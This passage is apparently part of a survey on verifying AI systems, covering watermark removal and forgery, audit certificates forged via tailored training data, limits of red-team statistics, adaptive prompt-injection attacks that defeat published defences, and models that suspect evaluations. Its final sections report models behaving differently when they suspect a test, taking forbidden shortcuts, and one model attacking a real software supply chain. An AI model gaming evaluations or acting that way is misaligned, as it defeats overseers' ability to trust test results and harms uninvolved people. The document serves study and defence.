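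Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated a limit on how much an attacker can damage the watermark in a strict version of the scheme, which never uses red tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens, an attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens can turn at most 400 red, because each change affects only that token and the next. The remaining 600 green tokens still give z ≈ 6.3. An attacker must change roughly a quarter of the tokens to remove the watermark, and a thorough rewording changes more than that. The strict version also spoils the text, since it can forbid "Obama" after "Barack".

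The softer version worked well on unedited text. At the threshold of 4, the detector caught 98.4% of 200-token continuations of news articles. Most of the passages it missed were predictable, such as text the model had memorised. The green list has little effect on such passages because the model has little choice of words.

The false-alarm rate is less certain than the formula suggests. The formula treats each token as a separate coin toss, but people repeat themselves. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", every repetition of the name adds a green token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* found in 2026 tests that the z-scores of unmarked text from language models do not follow the bell curve that the test assumes. In three tests of 500 texts each, *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for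 Large Language Models* (2023) found 56, 34 and 12 false alarms, more each time than the theoretical rate allowed.

These errors occurred without an attacker because the assumption that tokens are independent is false for ordinary text. A university would need to test about 100,000 essays known to be human-written, with no false alarms, to confirm with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 3 in 100,000.

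### Hiding the mark in the model's random choices

The green-list scheme changes how often the model uses certain tokens, so someone with enough responses could detect the watermark. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) avoids this by changing the random numbers the model uses to pick tokens, rather than the tokens' probabilities.

An error-correcting code adds structure to a string of bits so that a receiver can recognise it even after some bits have changed. In a pseudorandom code, these strings, called codewords, look random to anyone without the key. To watermark a response, the program draws a new codeword and uses it in place of the random numbers that the model would normally use to choose tokens. If each token is a single bit, the text's bits tend to match the codeword's, which makes the text a noisy copy of the codeword. A detector with the key can recognise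 this copy without the prompt or the original codeword.

In the main construction, the key is a list of parity checks. Each check names t positions in the codeword whose bits must add up to an even number. A random string passes about half of the checks. If errors have flipped each bit of a codeword with probability p, it passes a given check with probability

*½ + ½(1 − 2p)^t.*

For t = 3 and p = 0.3, this is 53.2%. With 10,000 checks, a random string would score 50%, give or take half a percentage point, so the detector can easily recognise the codeword. At p = 0.5, both would score about 50%, so the detector could not tell them apart.

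Checks on three positions are too easy to discover. A codeword of 20,000 bits has about 1.3 trillion possible triples, few enough for a determined attacker to search. Longer checks are harder to find but weaken the signal. With t = 10 and p = 0.3, the score is 50.005%, and the detector would need more than two billion checks to distinguish that from 50%. The construction also needs more positions than checks, so the text would have to be impossibly long. Christ and Gunn let t grow slowly with the length of the codeword, which is enough for their theorem. But the theorem describes what happens as texts get longer, so it doesn't show that a watermark in an essay of ordinary length can survive 30% errors.

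The proof of undetectability assumes that no efficient program can solve certain problems about noisy linear equations, chiefly learning parity with noise. The robustness guarantee also requires the text to be long and unpredictable enough and the errors to be random. Under these conditions, the mark survives substitutions at any fixed rate below 50%. If the text also has few repeated words, the mark survives deletions at any fixed rate below 100%.

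An earlier version of the paper contained two mistakes. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that one assumption was false for the settings used. The robustness proof also did not account for how errors in one part of a long response can depend on codewords in earlier parts, and so indirectly on the key. Christ and Gunn fixed both mistakes by changing the settings and scrambling each codeword with random bits. Attacking the finished scheme would probably not have revealed either mistake.

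Other gaps lay in how the proofs defined the attacker. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, pointed out that existing proofs covered only one response to one prompt, which excluded a student who asks for three drafts and combines them. They proved that one earlier undetectable scheme is also robust in this case, but had to withdraw their previous claim that a general argument covered several schemes. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) deals with attackers who can see many marked outputs and query the detector, and *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) considers attackers who submit images to the detector in batches.

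### A random walk away from the mark

All these robustness proofs assume that the attacker can make only limited edits. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, asked what happens when the attacker can make any edits that keep the quality of the text. For example, a student who wants to hide the use of a chatbot only needs an essay that would get the same grade, even if its meaning changes.

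Their theorem makes two assumptions:

- **The attacker can judge quality.** Given a prompt and a response, the attacker can tell how good the response is, at least up to the standard of the watermarked model.
- **The attacker can make small random changes.** A reasonable share of the changes must leave the quality at least as high as before. Repeated changes must also be able to lead from any good response to any other, and after enough of them the result must no longer depend on the starting point.

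The attacker makes a random change, such as replacing a few words, and keeps it only if the response is still at least as good as the original. After enough steps, the response is effectively a random choice from all the good ones. The attacker never used the key, so the final response doesn't depend on it. Any usable detector must have few false alarms, so it almost never flags such a response.

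If the false-alarm rate is f, the basic theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about (1 − f)/2, or 45% for f = 10%. The rate is halved because the theorem makes the second assumption only for responses of at least median quality. Extending the assumption to nearly all responses brings the success rate close to 1 − f. The attacker doesn't need access to the detector or even to know which scheme the developer used.

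Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three text watermarks, using 200-token news articles written by Llama2-7B. A smaller model, T5-XL, replaced short stretches of text. They used a model trained on human preferences, along with GPT-3.5, to reject changes that made the article worse. They also attacked two image watermarks by repeatedly repainting small squares. GPT-4 compared each altered output with the original, scoring 1 if it strongly preferred the altered one, −1 if it strongly preferred the original, and 0 otherwise. The p-value is the probability that unmarked content would look at least as marked as the content being tested.

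| Watermark | Content | Average p-value before | Average p-value after | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | Text | 0.002 | 0.187 | −0.09 |
| Unigram (the same green list throughout) | Text | Below 0.000001 | 0.208 | −0.08 |
| EXP (preserves the word probabilities) | Text | Below 0.0002 | 0.312 | −0.07 |
| Stable Signature | Image | 0.000006 | 0.059 | −0.09 |
| Invisible Watermark | Image | 0.00002 | 0.206 | −0.14 |

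A score of −0.09 means that GPT-4 strongly preferred the original about nine percentage points more often than the altered version. The scores for text cover only successful attacks. T5-XL could not have written articles this good by itself. When it tried, GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked version in all 40 comparisons.

The experiments test only part of the second assumption. Nobody knows how many steps a walk needs before its result no longer depends on its starting point, and for long texts the number could be enormous. In practice, an attacker can stop much sooner. For the green-list scheme, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and a detector with a threshold of 4 would have missed many of the articles well before the average fell that low.

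Other attacks need less computation. Chang, Hassani and Shokri (2024), in *Watermark Smoothing Attacks in Language Models*, noted that a watermark leaves most of its signal where the model's prediction of the next token is uncertain. Their attack uses a much smaller model without a watermark to replace only those tokens, which does little harm to the text because many tokens would fit there. They tested ten watermarks, and in some cases detection fell to zero while the text remained good.

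Another theorem seems to contradict the impossibility result. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) proved that an attacker cannot remove their watermark without ruining the model, even with full access to its weights. They add a small random number to the score that the final layer gives each token, and the detector checks whether the text favours the tokens whose scores went up. An attacker who knew the original model could use that instead, so the proof assumes that the attacker's uncertainty about the original follows a bell curve centred on the marked model. An attacker who doesn't know the right direction has to make a very large change to cancel the mark. The strongest attack they tested cut detection to 50% only when text quality had fallen to 0 out of 100.

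The two theorems are compatible because they assume attackers with different knowledge and tools. Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who can recognise good text and edits the model's output. Christ and colleagues consider one who knows too little about good text and edits the model itself, and their proof covers only changes to the final layer's bias terms. A developer who publishes a model with this watermark has a guarantee only against the second kind of attacker.

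### When half the bits are random

The impossibility theorem does not specify how much editing a watermark can survive. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure for watermarks made of bits.

No watermarking scheme can have few false alarms and also guarantee detection against every attacker who may independently change slightly more than half of the bits. Such an attacker can replace every bit of a marked string with the result of a coin toss, which changes about half of the bits and leaves a completely random string. The detector must then either miss this string or also flag random strings that never had a mark. This holds regardless of anyone's computing power. With q possible symbols instead of two, the limit is 1 − 1/q, or three-quarters for four symbols.

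Under the theorem, a mark can still survive when more than half of the bits change. For example, flipping every bit produces the exact inverse of the marked string, which a detector could easily recognise. The limit of one half could not be any lower, as a simple scheme from Francati and colleagues shows. It uses the key itself as the codeword, and the detector counts disagreements with it. Among 10,000 bits, a random string disagrees with the key in about 5,000 places, give or take 50, so a marked string with 4,500 changes still stands out. Christ and Gunn's guarantee for random substitutions also covers any rate below one half, so no later scheme can improve on that rate.

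To test whether the limit matters in practice, Francati and colleagues attacked an image watermark based on a pseudorandom code. The scheme hides the codeword in the signs, positive or negative, of 16,384 numbers that Stable Diffusion turns into a picture. The detector works backwards from the picture to those numbers. It recovers only about 90% of the signs, even when the picture hasn't been edited.

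| Edit | Wrong signs | Wrong signs after error correction |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur and colour adjustments | Up to 26% | Below 1% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 32% | 10% |
| Strong WebP compression | 34% | 15% |
| Cropping the edges and enlarging the picture to its old size | About 50% | 49% in one example |

The watermark survived the noise, blur, colour changes and compression, even when they visibly damaged the picture. Cropping 15 pixels from each side of a 512-pixel picture and enlarging the rest was almost invisible, yet it defeated the detector in all of more than 1,000 tests. Cropping 5 pixels did not reliably defeat it.

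The theorem does not explain this failure, despite the 50% figure, because cropping and enlarging a picture is not the same as redrawing each sign at random, as Francati and colleagues acknowledge. Two of their other tests suggest that cropping and enlarging mostly moves the pattern instead of destroying it. Only 16.7% of the signs were wrong when they cropped the picture and filled the missing border with black, and 12.1% were wrong when they shrank a picture and enlarged it again. A detector that tried several sizes and positions might therefore find the mark again, although each extra attempt would add a chance of a false alarm. The failure does not contradict the robustness proof for pseudorandom codes, which covers random errors in the bits and not a shift of the whole picture.

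### Proofs against forgery

Some people want to forge a watermark rather than remove it. If anyone can run the green-list detector, anyone can also rebuild the lists and write a threatening letter mostly in green tokens, so that the developer's model appears to have written it. The bound on false alarms doesn't cover this, because it assumes the author had no contact with the key. It also doesn't protect an honest student who reads a chatbot's answer and rewrites it so heavily that little of the original remains, since the new text may still be statistically related to the key.

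Ordinary digital signatures prevent forgery, but they become invalid if a single character changes. Earlier unforgeable watermarks used them and so were not robust. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, proved both properties for one scheme, along with undetectability. It works in three steps:

1. **Summarise.** The program writes text in blocks of fixed length. It computes a short summary of each block, from which a detector can later tell whether another block is nearly the same.
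2. **Sign.** It signs the summary with a secret key and hides the summary and signature in the next block.
3. **Check.** The detector extracts the hidden data from each block, verifies the signature and compares the summary with the block before.

A forger would need either a new valid signature or a very different block that matches an old summary. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no one with realistic computing power can produce either.

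The guarantee covers only substitutions. Inserting one word near the beginning shifts all the later blocks, so the detector may no longer recognise them. The proof against forgery also leaves out the final block. A small change can reverse a text's meaning, such as from "this dose is safe" to "this dose is fatal", and the detector may still attribute the result to the model because it is close to what the model wrote. Lin and colleagues partly address this with a version of the scheme that recovers the original wording, so that a reader can compare it with the altered text.

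### Marks in everyday use

Proofs can make a watermark look more or less reliable than it is in tests. Some schemes are provably robust to one class of edits but fail after a paraphrase or a crop, which the proof doesn't cover. In the other direction, the impossibility theorem applies to the green-list scheme, yet the detector caught 98.4% of unedited text. Similarly, the theorems showing that content filters must make some mistakes don't rule out useful filters.

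Suppose 1,000 of a university's 10,000 essays come from a watermarked chatbot. Seven hundred students paste the text unchanged, and 300 use a program that always removes the mark. A detector as good as the one in the green-list tests would find about 689 of the 700 and none of the 300. If the theoretical false-alarm rate is right, it would wrongly accuse fewer than one of the other 9,000 students on average. This might satisfy the university, but not an election authority looking for organised disinformation, because the people it most wants to catch are those who remove the mark. Zhang and colleagues say that removable watermarks can keep AI-generated text out of training data and make misuse harder, but will not stop a determined attacker.

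Google's SynthID, the best-known watermark in public use, marks images, video, audio and text. On 7 October 2026, Google opened its detector to everyone, and *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) says that it recognises content from Google's AI and from partners' tools. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes the mark as intended to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots. To turn this design aim into a guarantee, Google would have to state how strong each edit may be, how often the detector finds the mark after such edits and how often it flags unmarked content.

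A negative result from the detector is only weak evidence that a person made the file. As Rijo notes in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (2026), it cannot prove this, because the file may come from a model without SynthID or may have lost its watermark. Public access also lets an attacker edit a picture until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Google slows this down by barring bulk queries, but the random-walk attack needs no detector.

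Regulators face the same choice between a modest requirement and an impossible one. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way, using methods that are robust "as far as this is technically feasible". The Act itself sets no detection rate and does not say whether the mark must withstand deliberate attempts to remove it. No developer could meet a requirement for an unremovable mark wherever the assumptions of the impossibility theorem hold. A standard that listed particular edits and maximum error rates would require less, but an independent laboratory could test compliance with it.

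## Cryptographic certificates that a model passed an audit

An independent auditor needs some access to a model to test it, but many companies want to keep their models secret. Suppose an insurance company uses a model to approve or deny claims. A regulator wants to know that the model decides at least 95% of claims correctly, but the company doesn't want to reveal the model's weights or the customer records used to train it. With cryptography, the company can prove that the model meets the standard without revealing either, and later prove to each customer that the same model decided their claim.

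### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The company first publishes a commitment, which is a short string made by putting the weights and a long random number through a hash function. Nobody can work out the weights from this string, and the company cannot find different weights that produce it.

A zero-knowledge proof then convinces the regulator that a statement about the committed model is true, without revealing anything else. For example, someone can prove to a colour-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball differ in colour. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Someone who sees the colours can always tell whether the friend swapped them. A bluffer would guess right half the time, and so would survive 20 rounds only about once in a million tries. The friend never learns which ball is red. For a model, software turns the calculation into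 equations, and random checks expose a false equation with overwhelming probability.

Many published schemes follow roughly this order:

1. **Send.** The regulator sends the company an audit set, say 1,000 past claims with the right decisions.
2. **Commit.** The company publishes a commitment to its model and, in some schemes, another to its training data.
3. **Prove.** The company proves that the committed model decides at least 95% of the audit claims correctly. It may also have to prove that it trained the model properly on the committed data.
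4. **Certify.** The regulator approves the commitment.
5. **Answer.** The company sends each customer a decision, with a proof that the committed model produced it.

The last step prevents the company from passing the audit with one model and then using another.

### Training data forged to fit the audit

In this order, the company sees the audit set before it commits to a model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (July 2026) shows how a dishonest company could exploit this.

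Suppose the company wants to save money by denying claims. It puts the audit claims into its training data with the right decisions. For each one, it adds near-copies labeled "deny", each with a single feature, such as the claimant's age, raised or lowered slightly. With ten features, each audit claim gets 20 near-copies. The company then trains a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by asking a series of threshold questions, until it fits every training example. The tree decides every audit claim correctly, but the researchers proved that it approves a claim only if all its features are almost identical to those of an audit claim, so it denies nearly everyone else.

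Requiring a proof of honest training does not help, because the company made up the data before training and then trained the model honestly on it.

The researchers tested the attack on six public datasets, with audit sets of 500 or 1,000 records. They gave the near-copies the wrong label to make the model as inaccurate as possible on new data. In one case, the model scored over 99% on the audit set but below 30%, worse than chance, on fresh records from the same distribution. In another test, closer to the insurer's aims, the tree denied almost every fresh case, while its denial rate on the audit set stayed close to that of an honestly trained model. Its accuracy on fresh cases was about 60%, because "deny" was the right answer about 60% of the time.

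A company can also raise its model's score if it knows only part of the audit set. If it knows half, a model that is right 90% of the time on other claims will score about 95%.

The regulator could ask for further proof that the training data resemble the audit data, but the company can defeat this by adding many copies of the audit claims. In the experiments, the forged data were closer to the audit set than honest data were on standard tests of averages and spread. At a setting that should flag about 5% of honest datasets, the tests flagged none of the forged ones. The researchers proved that this works against a broad family of tests in which no single record has much effect on the result. A search for duplicate records would fall outside that family, but the company could alter each copy slightly.

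The attack also worked on XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, after the researchers added more copies of the audit data. The evidence that it works on neural networks is weaker. On employment records, networks averaged 69.83% on fresh data and 88.82% on the audit set, so they would have failed an audit that required 95%.

### Forged certificates of fairness and privacy

Demographic parity, a common measure of fairness, compares how often a model approves people from two groups. To pass an audit of this measure, the company gives the audit records random labels, so that the model approves men and women in the audit set about equally often, and labels the near-copies by sex alone. On three datasets, the resulting models had a gap in approval rates close to zero on the audit set and close to 100 percentage points on fresh data, where they approved nearly everyone of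 one sex and nearly nobody of the other.

A scheme called Confidential-DPproof lets a company prove that it trained a model with DP-SGD, but the company can still weaken the privacy of people it wants to expose by copying their records in the training data. This attack requires no knowledge of the audit data. Ten copies of a patient's record weaken a guarantee of ε = 1 to ε = 10, and the repeated documents in VaultGemma's training data weaken its guarantee in the same way.

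### Valid proofs about the wrong data

None of these attacks produces a false proof. The insurer's model gets over 99% of the audit claims right, and customers receive that model's decisions. Even a customer whose claim it wrongly denies would get a valid proof with the denial. The proof limits errors only on the 1,000 known audit claims, but the regulator cares about errors on future claims.

The researchers reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three are open to forgery as designed: Confidential-DPproof; Confidential-PROFITT, a fairness scheme that assumes the company commits to its real training data; and P2NIA, in which the company supplies the audit set itself. The papers on the other three do not specify when the company sees the audit data, but they suggest using public datasets, which the company would know in advance. Nicolas Papernot, one of the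 researchers, had helped design both Confidential-DPproof and Confidential-PROFITT.

The remaining three schemes resist forgery in different ways. One, from 2022, makes the company commit before it sees the test data, and both sides pay a deposit to discourage cheating. OATH checks fairness on the decisions that real customers receive. FairProof gives each customer a certificate about their own case. Even these schemes' guarantees cover only the cases they check, not future ones.

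### Drawing the test data after the commitment

The fix is for the company to commit to its model before the regulator draws fresh claims at random. The company then proves how the committed model performs on those claims. Because it cannot change the model after seeing them, the model's accuracy on them is a fair estimate of its accuracy on similar claims.

The new theorem makes this precise. Let t be the error rate that the regulator wants to allow, n the number of fresh claims, and m a margin for chance. The model passes if its error rate on the fresh claims is at most t + m. A model whose true error rate is at most t should pass, and one whose true error rate is above t + 2m should fail. In either case,

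*Pr[wrong verdict] ≤ 2e^(−2nm²),*

apart from the tiny chance that someone breaks the cryptography. For example, with t = 5%, 10,000 claims and a margin of two percentage points, a model passes if it gets at most 7% of the claims wrong. A model with a true error rate above 9% has less than one chance in 1,000 of passing. Halving the margin requires four times as many claims.

A regulator who sets t at 5% can therefore be confident only of 91% accuracy. To be confident of 95% with the same 10,000 claims, the regulator would have to set t at 1%, and some models that meet the 95% standard would fail. The researchers prove a similar result for demographic parity, in which the size of the smaller group determines the precision.

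The theorem requires the audit claims to be independent of the model, so each set can be used for only one audit. The company needs the claims to calculate its proof, and afterwards it can build its next model around them or pass them to another company. Public benchmarks fail this condition from the start. The regulator can collect new claims for every audit, use more elaborate cryptography that hides the claims from the company, or audit the decisions that real customers receive. Even with new claims each time, repeated attempts are a problem. At the error rate above, a company that submitted 1,000 bad models could have nearly an even chance of getting one through.

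The guarantee also covers only average performance on claims like those in the sample, so the model may do worse if next year's customers are different. A dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor that random claims are very unlikely to reveal, and the model could still pass an audit of its average accuracy. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes such a backdoor, which lets the trainer generate adversarial examples at will.

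The researchers have no complete fix for privacy, because the company has to choose the training data. They suggest that each person could sign their record with a digital key, so that the company could prove every record has a different signer. This would prevent simple copying, but someone would have to confirm that the keys belong to real people, and nobody has proved the idea secure against other kinds of forgery.

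### Auditing a secret language model

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the safer order to language models. The auditor chooses a measure, the developer commits to the weights, and the auditor chooses the test texts only after that. The developer then proves the model's loss on those texts, which measures how badly it predicts each next token. For a safety audit, the texts could be refusals of harmful requests.

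The main calculations in a proof for a 512-token text took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. Liang and colleagues added up these times from tests of separate operations on artificial numbers, rather than measuring them in an audit of a real model. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of texts, an audit with 10,000 texts would take about five to seven days on one graphics processor for the smaller models.

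The proof covers a copy of the model with weights rounded to whole-number units, because proving ordinary floating-point arithmetic would take more computation. As with robustness certificates, the deployed model could therefore behave slightly differently from the certified one. Liang and colleagues also warn against reading a certificate as a broader guarantee of the model's safety or origin.

### What a proof of training can attest

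Regulators may also want to know how a company trained its model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of proof. One shows that every training step followed the declared method on committed data, and the other shows a single property, such as the loss that Liang and colleagues certify. The first kind ties the model to a committed dataset but does not show that the data is genuine. For example, a company could use *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026), the first zero-knowledge proof of training for XGBoost, for a model trained on forged data.

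*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) partly solves this. Its proofs fail if the developer uses a record that a declared data policy does not allow, or exceeds a quota for some type of data. That helps if the policy allows only records from sources the developer does not control.

Full proofs of training still require a lot of computation. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) estimate that proving every training step for VGG-11, a small image network, would take 118,671 hours, more than 13 years. They instead prove the value of a measure of how much the network's error rises when its weights change slightly, which takes 89 minutes. In their experiments, this measure flagged models with backdoors that test accuracy had missed. But the link between the measure and performance on new data is mostly empirical, and they assume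 that the company cannot forge its dataset.

An approach that needs less computation is to record the training run and repeat parts of it. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) take a short fingerprint of the model at every update and replay a random 1% of the updates. For models with up to two billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long. A verifier can check whether a given text was in the declared training data. If replaying were the only check, 100 false updates would escape detection about 37% of the time, and 500 would escape less than 1% of the time. The fast version assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with a disguised program running on the trainer's own computer, an assumption based on engineering judgement rather than proof.

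Replaying parts of a training run matters because statistics about the run are easy to fake. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) found that invented runs built from genuine statistics looked no more suspicious than honest ones on any statistical test tried. Replaying randomly chosen segments did catch them, but the experiments used networks with at most 500,000 parameters.

Nobody has yet built a system that can prove how a frontier model was trained. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a design in which the developer commits to the data, architecture and starting weights, independent devices record the messages between the machines, and an auditor demands proofs of randomly chosen steps. The proofs would cover the real floating-point arithmetic. They could also show how much computation a run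 used. The EU AI Act uses this figure to identify models with systemic risk, and regulators now get it from the developers. The designers estimate that a prototype would take about three years to build and add roughly 2–10% to the cost of training. Their design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning after the main training run, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

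## What unsuccessful attacks on a language model show

Nobody can yet prove much about a frontier model, so most claims that one is safe rest on failed attacks. How strongly those attacks support such a claim depends mainly on how the testers chose which ones to try.

### No failures in n trials

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability p each time someone uses it. If testers make n independent trials, the probability that they see no harmful answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, since a clean result would be even less likely at any larger p. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

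*p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.*

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03% of uses. A chatbot with ten million uses a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the testers would need 30 million trials without a failure. The same rule gave the limit of three in a million for memorised sequences in VaultGemma.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the testers recognise every failure. Suppose the 10,000 prompts are 100 requests, each worded in 100 slightly different ways. If the model treats all wordings of a request alike, the testers have only 100 independent trials, and the limit rises to 3%. If an automated grader misses half of the harmful answers, the limit doubles.

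### Attackers who search

At a failure rate of 0.03%, someone who sends 10,000 typical messages has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A capable attacker does better by learning from each refusal instead of sending typical messages at random, and can reuse or share whatever works.

Amer and colleagues express the resulting risk as a lower bound on the expected loss per use:

*expected loss ≥ α · σ · λ,*

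where α is the probability that the user is an attacker, σ is the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the safeguards, and λ is the least harm such an output does. If one use in 100,000 is an attack and half of the attacks succeed, ten million uses a day produce 50 harmful outputs, however rarely the safeguards fail in ordinary use.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of attacker matters. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a model's rules, and prompt injections, in which someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. The reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2%, and standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting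 and Prompt Sandwiching. The table gives the success rates of attacks adapted to each defence.

| How the defence works | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
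| Uses a separate detector | Protect AI | Above 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Above 90% |
| | Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden check | Data Sentinel | 100% |
| | MELON | 95% |

The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Knowing the defence made the attack on MELON more successful; without that knowledge, it succeeded 76% of the time. Weak tests had made these defences look stronger than they were, as they had with the five unproved privacy defences.

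More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a competition. On a selected subset of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people collectively succeeded every time. The 100% figure pools many people's efforts, so it doesn't describe a typical attacker, but a developer has to worry about the best one. Simple programs find adversarial pictures more reliably than people do, but Nasr and colleagues found people more effective against language models. A failed automated attack on a language model is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed AutoAttack run on an image classifier. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

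### A stronger attacker a year later

By autumn 2026, newer models resisted most of these attacks. Attacks that people devised in a public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) asked in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* whether this meant prompt injection was solved.

In each of 100 scenarios, a model used software tools to carry out a task and read text that an attacker had altered. The attack succeeded if the model took a particular action unrelated to its task. The attackers were teams of AI models that could not see the target's reasoning. The table gives the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed.

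| Attacking model | Attempts allowed | Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted | Gemini 4 Argon resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 150 | 76% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 77% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 34% | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 10% | 66% |

A reader who saw only the first three rows could have used the 3/n rule to conclude that attacks would succeed in at most 3% of such scenarios. That conclusion is correct for those three attackers with 150 attempts, but the strongest attacker succeeded in 13% of scenarios, and in 34% with about twice as many attempts. The result also depends on what the attacker can see. Gemini 4 Argon resisted Gemini 3.8 Flash in all scenarios when its reasoning was hidden, and in 92% when Gemini 3.8 Flash could read that reasoning.

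These rates do not describe Google's products, because Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defences that operate outside the model. The actions they tried to trigger were also mostly harmless, so they gave a target model fewer signs of an attack. But the results show that a perfect score can depend on the attacker's ability, which improves with each generation of models.

Defences outside the model may hold up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the leak rate at 0.02%, but the rule assumes independent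 trials, and the attacker revised its attempts in response to earlier ones.

The kind of rule a defence enforces is a better reason for confidence. A program can check exactly whether a response contains a known password, though a disguised password might still get past it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that researchers have again tested most defences of this kind on fixed lists of attacks. One of them, CaMeL, allowed no successful injections within its threat model and completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Results from a fixed list don't show how CaMeL would fare against an attacker who had studied it.

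### Models that suspect a test

Some tests look for harmful behaviour that nobody has asked for. In Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) checked whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. Such a result is less informative if the models recognised the test. Apollo Research (2026) explains that a model that can deceive people and recognise tests could appear harmless in them and act differently once in use.

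AISI returned to the problem in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

Suppose, as a simplification, that a model always behaves perfectly when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 96% of 10,000 runs without a failure. Only the other 400 runs provide evidence about how it behaves when it has no such suspicion. The upper limit on its failure rate in unsuspecting use is therefore 3/400, or 0.75%, instead of 0.03%. At ten million such uses a day, that limit allows up to 75,000 failures a day. If the model suspected a test in every run, the results would set no limit on this rate.

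The 96% figure does not show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion. There is some evidence that suspicion can have this effect:

- **Anthropic's own audit.** Investigators examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that awareness of being in a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic did not estimate how large the effect was or whether it made the model's behaviour better or worse.
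- **Telling the model.** peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while for Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one artificial task, and its designer calls the findings very tentative.
- **Removing the awareness.** *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research from 2025, in which suppressing a model's awareness of the test reliably increased misbehaviour.

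Testers have already had to act on this concern. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research found so much test awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Suspicion would weaken the inference less if the model were just as suspicious in everyday use, because it would then behave the same way there as in tests. But a model that mistakes reality for a test can also be dangerous. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that these people were simulated. They recommend that testers count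 harmful behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model thought nobody real was involved.

### Backdoors that no test can find

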